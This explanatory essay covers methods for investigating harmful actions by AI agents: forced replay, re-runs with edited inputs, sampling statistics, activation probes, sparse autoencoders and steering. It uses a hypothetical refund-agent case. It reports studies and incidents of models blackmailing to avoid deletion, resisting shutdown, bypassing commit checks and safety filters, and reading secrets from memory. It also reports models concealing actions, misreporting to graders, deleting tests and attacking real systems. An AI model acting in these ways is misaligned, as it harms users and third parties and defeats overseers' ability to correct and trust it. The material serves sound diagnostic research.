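A related checkpoint may fit the log almost as well as the right one. To compare two candidates, the engineer subtracts one total log-probability from the other. On average, the difference favors the right checkpoint by the KL divergence between the two for each token. If that is 0.001, the expected difference over the 38 tokens of the refund output is 0.04, which is too small to tell the checkpoints apart. Over 5,000 tokens it is 5, which makes the text about 150 times as probable under the right checkpoint. But the two programs mentioned earlier differed by 0.0015 per token on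 a mixture-of-experts model with identical weights, so numerical differences between programs could hide a difference this small between checkpoints.

*API-TAIL* tested detection of a closely related model by mixing replies from Qwen3.6-27B into a set from its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. When the replies came from an outside provider and, on average, 20 of 200 were from the older model, the test detected the mixing in 33 per cent of audits with short replies and 69 per cent with longer ones. When the longer replies came from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7 per cent, even with a quarter of 400 replies replaced. With 10 per cent of replies replaced by a DeepSeek model's, the test detected the mixing in nearly every audit. Forced replay can therefore rule out an unrelated model, but if the shop's provider had updated the model a week before the refund, the checkpoint's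 hash might be the only way to tell which version ran.

A good match also does not prove that the log is complete. Each call is scored against its own context, so the logged calls can still match perfectly if the log omits an earlier call, such as an attempt to pass the case to staff that a filter blocked.

Tool results have to be checked against separate evidence because the model didn't write them. Suppose the lookup had returned "approved by staff" and someone later changed the field to blank in the log. If the model never mentioned the field, the replayed probabilities might hardly change. Investigators would have to compare the log with the order database and the payment company's records.

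Someone with access to the model could even fabricate the whole transcript by inventing the tool results and letting the model write the rest with a chosen seed. Every token the model wrote would then match on replay. Activation fingerprints offer even less protection, since a forger can run any text through the right model and save the resulting fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say a matching fingerprint proves that the model can reconstruct the activations from the text, but not that the model generated the text.

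## Re-running agents and changing one input at a time

Forced replay might show that the refund call was almost certain once the model had written its reasoning, but it can't show whether the agent would have issued the refund without the customer's email. To find that out, investigators have to re-run the agent many times, both with and without the email. Re-running a chatbot requires only the archived model and the text. An agent also looks things up and changes things as it runs, so investigators have to decide what its tools will do during the re-runs.

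### Live tools and a changed world

If the tools are still connected, the agent's actions during a re-run have real effects. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to software for replaying agent runs, warns that under the default setting a replayed refund call refunds the card a second time. A hundred re-runs of the camera shop's agent could send the customer up to $90,000.

The tools may also return different results. If the shop re-runs the agent a week later, the same lookup may return an order marked "refunded". The agent would then have a good reason not to pay, and the replay would seem to clear it.

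### Three ways to replace the tools

Investigators can answer the agent's tool calls with the logged results, run the tools on restored copies of the shop's data, or have a program simulate the results.

Recorded results work well while the agent repeats its logged actions. In the refund case, the log has results for the order lookup and the $900 refund call, but none for a call that passes the case to staff. If the agent makes that call instead, ZenML's software can stop the run, search other recorded runs for a matching call, return a prepared answer, or give the agent an error message.

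Each option can distort the result. Suppose 40 of 100 re-runs issue the refund and the other 60 try to pass the case to staff. If the software stops those 60 and the investigator counts only completed runs, the refund rate appears to be 100 per cent. The investigator should classify each stopped run by the action the agent attempted. An error message can distort the result more, because an agent that can't reach the staff may issue the refund instead.

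A recorded result can also be wrong for the situation even when it matches the agent's call. If the agent passes the case to staff and then looks up the order again, the log still supplies the blank approval field, although one of them might have filled it in by then.

A restored snapshot avoids this problem for everything it contains. Engineers load the order database and the agent's files as they were just before the incident, so the tools can compute real answers even to calls the agent never made in the original run. Each run needs its own copy of the snapshot, or a refund in one run will show up in the next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on diagnosing harmful actions by AI models, treats the transcript and file-system snapshots as the minimum for replicating an incident. The snapshot doesn't include outside services, such as the payment company's, and the post suggests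 having language models simulate their responses.

A simulator can respond to any call the agent makes, but its responses can determine the outcome. For example, if a simulated manager approves every request, refunds that were unauthorised in the original incident would be authorised in the re-run.

| Set-up | If the agent repeats its logged actions | If it does something new | Main source of error |
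|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | It receives exactly what it received before | The log has no answer | Old results that no longer fit the run |
| Restored snapshot | It receives the same answers, if the snapshot is complete | The tools compute a real answer | Outside services and people that the snapshot lacks |
| Simulated tools | It may receive something different | The simulator makes up an answer | False, inconsistent or obviously artificial answers |

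Investigators can combine the three methods by using recorded results until the run departs from the log, then switching to a snapshot and simulating only the outside services.

Investigators should first re-run the agent with nothing changed. ZenML advises stopping if this replay differs wildly from the original, because the run then depends on something the recording lacks. If the model samples its tokens at random, one unchanged run and one edited run are too few. For example, if the agent issues the refund in 42 per cent of unchanged runs, an edit that has no effect will still leave 58 per cent of runs without a refund. Investigators therefore have to compare rates over many runs.

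### Resampling from a chosen step

To resample an agent from a given step, an engineer also has to restore the environment to its state at that step. Comparing how often the harmful outcome occurs when resampling from different steps shows where it became likely.

Long runs have too many steps to test each one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a binary search. For a run of 64 steps, the engineer first resamples from step 32. If the harmful outcome is already common from there, the decisive step came earlier, so the engineer tries step 16 next. If not, the engineer tries step 48. Six rounds narrow 64 steps down to one. At 100 runs per round, that takes 600 runs instead of 6,400. The search assumes that the rate of harmful outcomes rises sharply only once. If it rises at step 10, falls at step 30 and rises again at step 50, the search may find only one of the two rises.

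The number of runs also limits which outcomes investigators can expect to see. If an outcome has probability q in each run, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, this must equal 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The approximation works for small q, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q. An outcome with a probability of 3 per cent takes about 100 runs to detect, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At a thousand such emails a month, the camera shop would issue a 1-in-10,000 refund about once every ten months, but a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about nine times out of ten.

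Estimating a rate this low takes even more runs. With 30,000 runs, the investigator can expect about three refunds, and the standard error is more than half the estimate. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the estimate requires about 25 refunds, which takes about 250,000 runs.

Starting the re-runs later in the transcript can make a rare action easier to reproduce. If the model issues the refund in 1 in 10,000 runs from the email, but in 1 in 20 runs from the point where its reasoning mentions the manager's agreement, then about 60 runs from that later point give a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund. These runs show what the model tends to do after writing that sentence, but not how often it writes the sentence.

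### Testing one cause

To test whether something contributed to the harm, an investigator removes or alters it, keeps everything else the same and compares the rates. Suppose the customer had also filled in the shop's returns form, so the agent has a case to handle even without the email. With the email, 42 of 100 runs end in an unauthorised refund. Without it, 3 of 100 do. The difference is 39 percentage points, with a standard error of

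√(0.42 × 0.58/100 + 0.03 × 0.97/100) ≈ 0.052.

The 95 per cent interval for the gap is 0.39 ± 1.96 × 0.052, or roughly 29 to 49 percentage points, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

The two rates also imply that the logged refund very probably depended on the email. Of every 100 runs with the email, like the logged one, 42 end in a refund, and no more than about 3 of those would have done so without it. At least 39 of the 42 refunds, or 93 per cent, therefore depended on the email.

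The test doesn't show which part of the email mattered. To find out, the investigator can delete only the sentence about the manager and run the agent again. If the rate falls from 40 in 100 to 5 in 100, that sentence accounts for most of the effect. If the rate stays at 40, another part of the email is responsible.

Small effects take far more runs to detect. With 100 runs of each version and rates near 40 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the rates extends about 14 points either way. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 42 to 37 per cent, the investigator needs about 1,500 runs of each version. An investigator who tests 20 edits that have no effect can expect one to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance, so any edit that seems to matter is worth testing again on fresh runs.

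A re-run has to start from the point where the changed input came in, because an input can affect the outcome through the reasoning that follows it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise rather than a jump at one sentence. If the camera shop's investigator deleted the email but left the logged reasoning that followed it, the agent might still issue the refund, which would make the email look harmless.

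Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such tests in a system called CHIVE. It generates 30 responses to a prompt, then a second model picks out something unexpected in them and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because the system prompt told it to write nothing except the tool call. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

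An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a company could afford one for every serious complaint. But with 30 responses per version, CHIVE can detect only large effects. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by no more than 15. They treat the measured rates as reliable but expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong.

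### The Grok investigation

The best-known use of such tests on a public product came after Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages on the social network X in July 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to an update on 7 July that mistakenly added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours.

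xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. In an ablation, researchers remove one component to see what changes. The company blamed three instructions to Grok: to speak bluntly and not fear offending "people who are politically correct"; to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply; and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce the views already present in a thread, including hate speech.

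The explanation is plausible, but xAI published no rates, no number of runs and no separate results for each line. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one line was enough to produce such messages or all three were needed, or how often Grok still posted them without the lines.

Hopman and colleagues did publish rates for a similar test, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes. In their scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. The blackmail that still occurred without the instruction must have another cause.

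Such a result may not carry over to other situations. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team also saw scheming drop to almost nothing without language that stressed the model's goals. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language in a different scenario, and Gemini 3 Flash still disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials.

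### Apparent shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. The group's report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Many readers took this as a sign of a drive to survive.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's reasoning suggested another explanation, that it was told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without a clear indication of which took priority. The team tested this by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem.

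| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths task | 100% |

A model that looked through its files before complying counted as non-compliant, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. The step from 84 to 100 per cent also combined two edits, one setting the priority and one adding an instruction to keep asking for problems. The second was added because the model had sometimes stopped calling tools altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

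By the 3/q rule, resistance could still occur in up to 0.3 per cent of cases even though all 1,000 runs were compliant. With the new instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also stopped resisting. They showed no resistance in 500 runs, so the upper limit is 0.6 per cent. Google DeepMind acknowledges that larger samples might reveal some resistance.

By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that in Palisade's own follow-up tests, stricter instructions mostly reduced the resistance without ending it, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's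 wording in its own set-up, that wording worked less well than DeepMind's. Testing a single edited version can therefore give a misleading answer, so investigators should try several wordings and positions.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the result doesn't show that ambiguity was the cause. The model may have reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but given more weight to an explicit order. In that case, the reasoning would still be present but would no longer show in the model's behavior. Someone replied that a drive to finish the task at hand was enough to explain the data, without assuming a general drive to survive.

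The experiments can't settle whether the resistance came from confusion about priorities or determination to finish the task. Adding an order tests a remedy, which can work without addressing the cause, just as a hard limit in the camera shop's scaffolding would stop the refund whatever had prompted it. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task removes both the conflict and any reason to resist in order to finish. The perfect compliance in that version, and in the one with the threat of replacement, counts against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but it is consistent with both explanations.

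### Interacting causes

Testing one element at a time can miss causes that can stand in for one another. Suppose the refund agent's context held both the customer's claim about the manager and a memory note that pre-approved this customer's refunds:

| | With the memory note | Without the memory note |
|---|---|---|
| With the manager claim | 42 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Without the manager claim | 40 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

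Removing either input alone hardly changes the rate, so an investigator who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. The investigator would see their effect only by removing both.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. It never made such a disclosure when they replaced the surveillance with harmless content, so the file clearly triggered it.

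They then removed possible motives. Taking out the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 per cent, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several motives together. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the original rate by only 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. After they had removed several other motives, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same change cut the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

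Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten elements allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the prompt. Investigators can use fewer runs by removing all the suspected causes together, checking that the behaviour stops, and then restoring each one by itself. This finds any element that is enough to cause the behaviour alone, but it misses two that cause it only together.

With so many possible edits, some combination will almost always make the behaviour disappear, whatever caused it. An explanation is more convincing if investigators write down its predictions before running the test. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper with six such case studies, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true cause in advance.

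In one of its cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a code change, but a check could block the commit because of hundreds of old errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. If the model was doing this to avoid work, it should have done it less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate fell smoothly. This gradual decline is stronger evidence for that explanation than a change in behaviour after a single deletion would be.

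### Edits that make the text unnatural

An edit can change more than the investigator intended. If someone deletes the $100 rule from the shop's system prompt but leaves a later reference to "the limit above", the prompt refers to a limit it no longer states, and any change in the model's behaviour may come from that inconsistency. An edit can also be incomplete. If the tool description repeats the $100 rule, deleting it from the system prompt alone won't show what the agent does without the rule.

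CHIVE uses a separate model to filter out edits that change several things at once. It also discards behaviour that shifts with any small rewording, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna, because those shifts can't be attributed to the specific edit. An investigator can check for this by making a few irrelevant edits of the same length and measuring how much the refund rate changes.

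Replacing part of an input often leaves a more natural text than deleting it. In another test by Singh and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making an evaluation too easy. R1 concealed this in 46.9 per cent of runs. When the note came from a human developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4 per cent, while in other models the same replacement at most halved it. The note's content was the same in both versions, which suggests that the change in source caused the drop. This is consistent with R1's reasoning, which often included the argument that it should act consistently with the earlier copy.

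Edits to the chain of thought are especially likely to sound wrong, because the model has its own way of writing. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of inserting doubts or ethical considerations into reasoning that was heading for blackmail. One used ready-made sentences, written by hand or taken from other transcripts. The other had the model continue from that point many times and picked a continuation with the desired meaning. The ready-made sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the model's own sentences cut the blackmail rate by up to 100 per cent. So if pasting "I should check the approval field" into the refund agent's reasoning changes nothing, an investigator can't conclude that checking the field was irrelevant.

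A model may restate a deleted sentence of reasoning a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content stayed away, and counted the attempts. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. This is good evidence that the written remarks about survival didn't drive the decision. It is weaker evidence that the threat itself didn't, because the threat stayed in the prompt and, like the professor's hint, could have affected the reasoning without appearing in it.

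### If the model takes the replay for a test

A common objection to these experiments is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The refund agent might realise this if a simulated manager answers within a second, or if the staff directory lists only one name.

This objection doesn't apply to resampling a single model call from the logged tokens. The archived model receives exactly the input it received during the incident, so it can't tell from that input that this is a replay. It might be able to tell once an investigator edits the context or the agent receives a tool result that isn't in the log.

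The original input may have looked like a test. In the shutdown experiments, Google DeepMind found that 33 per cent of Gemini's non-compliant runs contained remarks about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figure was 89 per cent among non-compliant runs with an advance warning, though there were fewer of these. If a real incident's transcript contains such remarks, the investigator can test them as a possible cause of the harm.

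A model that recognizes it is being tested does not always behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models worked out which bad action a test was looking for and took it on purpose. A replay with flaws the model can notice could therefore make the model seem more dangerous than it is, as well as less.

Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. The results of the investor experiment are somewhat reassuring, because fewer than 10 per cent of runs contained any mention of a test, and Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance at almost the same rate in those runs as in the others. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and runs that mention one may differ from the rest in other ways.

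The investigator can check this more directly by treating the signs of a test as one more input. They can run the refund agent with its recorded results, then again with one artificial detail added, such as the instant reply from the manager. If the refund rate stays the same, that detail probably distorted the other experiments very little. If the model's text doesn't show whether it recognised the test, the investigator can look for signs of recognition in its activations, or change those activations and see whether the behaviour changes too.

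## Inspecting the model's internals during a replay

Re-running the camera shop's agent with and without the customer's email can show that the refund depended on the sentence about the manager, but not how the model processed that sentence. The model may have treated the customer's claim as an approval, or it may have represented the payment as unapproved and issued the refund anyway. As with EchoLeak, the right fix depends on which happened.

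Forced replay recomputes the activations behind the logged refund, so an investigator who has the weights can look for evidence of either explanation. The investigator chooses a token, reads the activations there and forms a hypothesis. To test it, the investigator changes the activations, lets the model generate again, and checks whether the action changes.

### Where to look

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its results to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model computes the logits for the tool's name from the residual stream at the token just before it, so the investigator can start there.

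That token is often too late, because if the agent has just written "I will refund the order", the activations after it mostly reflect that sentence. Resampling can locate the earlier point where the outcome became likely. Suppose 42 per cent of runs end in a refund when they start from the email, 45 per cent when they start after the order lookup, and 93 per cent when they start after the sentence about the manager's agreement. The investigator should then read the activations just before that sentence, when a refund was still about as likely as not.

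In a forced replay, the model processes the refund call as part of the text, so a signal that appears only after the call may be a response to it. The call can't affect activations at earlier tokens, because they depend only on the text up to that point.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether the activations carry one piece of information that the investigator picks in advance. Engineers collect texts in which some fact holds and similar texts in which it doesn't, run the model on both sets, and subtract the average activations:

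w = mean(a | payment not approved) − mean(a | payment approved)

Here a is the list of activations at the chosen token and layer. A new text's score is w · a, a sum of products like the one that gives a logit. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) in the unapproved cases and (1, 2) in the approved ones. Then w = (2, −1). The point halfway between the averages scores 2.5, and we can use that score as the threshold. If the refund agent's activations were (2.8, 1.2), they would score 4.4, well above the threshold, on the unapproved side.

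This would suggest that the model represented the missing approval when it issued the refund, but not that this information affected its decision. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the two sets of texts. If a field was blank in every unapproved example and contained a name in every approved one, the probe might only detect whether that field is blank.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's testing, uses several vectors of this kind. Researchers derived emotion vectors by contrasting activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions, and personality vectors by prompting models to act with different personalities. To detect whether the model registered that it was being tested, they built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. That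 probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with another measure of the same thing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, on the assumption that a model stores many concepts as overlapping directions in the same list of numbers. It converts the list a into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild a from it:

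f = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry fᵢ shows how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise, in a common version,

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises having many features active at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

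After training, people or language models label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens whose logits it raises, so a label such as "deception" is an interpretation of examples. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post on criticisms of the field, discusses the objections that training SAEs is more art than science and that SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. An investigator who already has a specific question may therefore do better with a probe, while the SAE is more useful for suggesting questions.

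### Attribution

Dozens of features may be active just before the refund call, including some for cameras and polite emails. Attribution estimates which of them made the call more likely. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's version. It uses the loss L = −ln P, where P is the probability of the completion under study. For feature i at token t, the method estimates how L would change if the activation along the feature's direction dᵢ had its average value ā · dᵢ instead of its actual value aₜ · dᵢ. If L would rise, the feature had made the completion more likely.

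Running the model once for each feature would be too expensive, since their SAE typically has two million. Instead, they compute the gradient gₜ, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each activation, and approximate the rise in the loss for all features at once:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Suppose a feature labelled "claims of authority" is 2.5 above its average, and raising it by 1 would lower the loss by 0.4. Then gₜ · dᵢ = −0.4 and the attribution is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Returning the feature to its average would multiply the probability of the refund call by about e⁻¹, or 0.37. A camera feature could be far more active and still have an attribution of zero if changing it had no effect on the loss.

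The approximation holds only while the gradient stays roughly constant, so it can be far off for an action that was nearly certain. If the model gives the refund tool a probability of 99 per cent and the escalation tool 1 per cent, their logits differ by 4.6, and a small change in that gap hardly affects the loss. A feature that contributed 6 to the gap would get an attribution of only about 0.06, yet removing it would lower the probability of a refund to about 20 per cent and raise the loss by 1.6. The investigator can avoid this error by attributing the difference between the two logits instead of the loss, or by removing the leading candidate features one at a time and rerunning the model.

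Dupre la Tour and Mossing filter out features that any answer would need by taking two completions of the same prompt, one with the bad behaviour and one without, and computing the difference between their attributions. In the refund case, investigators would compare the logged run with one in which the model passed the case to staff. The two researchers also advise using text that the model itself generated, because attribution is meant to find what caused a completion, not what could have caused it. Text from a logged incident meets that condition if the archived checkpoint is the one that generated it.

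Researchers tested the method on two models with known faults. One had learned to give wrong health information and had also become misaligned in unrelated areas, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They picked the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution, using 35 pairs of completions for the first model and 148 for the second. These included more features that could change the behaviour than did the 100 features whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a sound one.

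The same feature ranked first for both faults. It activated most strongly on heated political arguments, and the tokens it promoted included "outrage" and "screaming". Amplifying this "provocative" feature in models without these faults increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. An investigator who looked only for features labelled "flattery" or "bad medical advice" would have missed it.

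An incident can also happen because a feature is inactive or less active than usual. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that became less active after training on bad advice. Several related to a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. Likewise, a representation of caution that is active when the refund agent handles similar emails correctly may have been inactive during the incident. A search restricted to active features would miss this.

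### Changing the activations

Attribution is an estimate, so the investigator still has to intervene. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The control run uses a prompt of the same length that differs only in the fact of interest, such as an order whose approval field reads "refused" instead of being blank. Let m be the refund tool's logit minus the escalation tool's. The share of the difference that one patch explains is

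(m after the patch − m in the incident) / (m in the control − m in the incident).

If m is 3.8 in the incident and −1.2 in the control, and a patch at the approval field lowers it to 2.3, the share is −1.5 / −5.0, or 30 per cent. Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows where information about the field enters the computation and where it reaches the token that decides the call.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates:

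a → a + αv

The vector v can come from a probe or an SAE feature. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic adds the vector at every token, sometimes in several layers, then samples new continuations. If α is too large, the model outputs nonsense, which also prevents a refund, so an experiment needs a control for the disturbance itself. For example, the unmodified model might issue the refund in 42 of 100 runs, but in only 12 with the "claims of authority" feature suppressed. If it still issues the refund in 38 to 45 runs when any of ten random features is suppressed by the same amount, the fall to 12 is good evidence that the "claims of authority" direction affects whether the model issues the refund.

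Dupre la Tour and Mossing use random features as such a baseline. They also suppress a feature in the faulty model and amplify it in a sound one. If suppression reduces the faulty behaviour and amplification induces it, the behaviour depends on the feature, and the feature is enough to push an otherwise sound model toward it.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has developed a method that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, takes the activations at a token and writes a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activations h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

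‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

An explanation that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, but the formula does not require the explanations to be true. They sometimes mention details that are not in the context, such as a particular king when the context mentions only his dynasty.

The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the foreign language well before the model wrote in it, and suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native speaker. In the Russian case, replacing the word "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch, which is consistent with the explanations referring to Russian before that word appeared. The researchers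 then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers, which confirmed the lead independently of the verbalizer.

Investigators can also edit an explanation, convert both versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference between them. In a test with a rhyming couplet, researchers used this method to change a planned "rabbit" to a "mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

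### Logged misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic applies these tools to episodes from training and from its employees' use of Claude Code, a programming agent. Most of these episodes involve early versions of the model.

| Logged episode | What the tools found | Causal test on the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Searched another program's memory for signing credentials | Features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure | Steering the unsafe-code feature in either direction reduced the search |
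| Told the user in a code comment to add a permissions flag that a safety filter had blocked | Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy | None reported |
| Gave itself forbidden file access with code that erased itself afterwards | Features for backdoors, manipulation and concealment; verbalizer text about avoiding detection | None reported |
| Submitted an answer it had seen by accident, with a widened margin of error | Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion | None reported |
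| Used forbidden macros and set a variable saying it had not | Verbalizer text about misleading a checker | None |
| Deleted a test file that its own change had broken | A feature for knowing rule-breaking; verbalizer text about graders | None |
| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | None reported |

In the credential case, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. The user replied that the model had managed it before. The model then searched files and running processes, and finally tried to read secrets from a supervising program's memory. The unsafe-code feature peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory.

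When researchers suppressed that feature, the search stopped and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Strong amplification also reduced the search, because the model now called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, but at higher strengths the model refused instead. Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgement of it. An investigator who had tried only suppression would have concluded that the feature simply caused the search. Testing several strengths in both directions, and reading the new outputs as well as counting them, guards against this mistake.

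A larger experiment studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers cut real transcripts just before the action and sampled new continuations while steering the model with various vectors. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and increased destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

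The researchers then examined the original activations without steering. The positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than in similar transcripts where the model had stopped to reason, and the other two groups were less active. The causal test and the matched comparison agree across many cases, which is much stronger evidence than an active feature in a single transcript. It is less clear why calm should be harmful. Anthropic suggests a parallel with people, who ruminate more in a bad mood, but the results would have been the same if the vectors affected reasoning length for an unrelated reason.

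In the case of the blocked flag, features for secrecy and evasion were active while the model wrote its comment, although the comment mentioned neither. The verbalizer's text, however, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciles these results by interpreting the features as a record that the model was getting around a check, without any judgement that this was wrong. Someone who had seen only the feature labels would probably have reported deliberate concealment.

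In one incident, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, but the model's search was too broad and returned them, revealing an answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and their absence supports the view that the broad search was a mistake. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The internals added less about the model's later decision to make the margin of error "tight but not implausibly tight", because that decision was already in its written reasoning.

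Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article on these findings, concludes that the model knew its actions broke the rules, took them anyway and then lied. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, especially for the cases without a causal test. Anthropic says it is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no separate hidden goal.

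### When the chain of thought misleads

In a more serious case, Anthropic drew a wrong conclusion from a model's chain of thought. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Its reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation.

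Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdraws this account. The company now says it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based only on what the model wrote. The main evidence comes from re-runs with altered inputs. The model kept attacking when edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the edits made this unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5, given each tool result without the earlier context, were also much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

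The internal evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic says that it "weakly" suggests the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. For an internal research model that broke into other systems, the activations weakly suggest that the model rationalised the evidence to continue. In both cases, the conclusion would stand without the activation readings, which partially corroborate it.

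Anthropic had already reported in its June system card for Mythos 5, based on its interpretability analyses, that the model represented reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. That finding did not predict the attacks, and Anthropic writes that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

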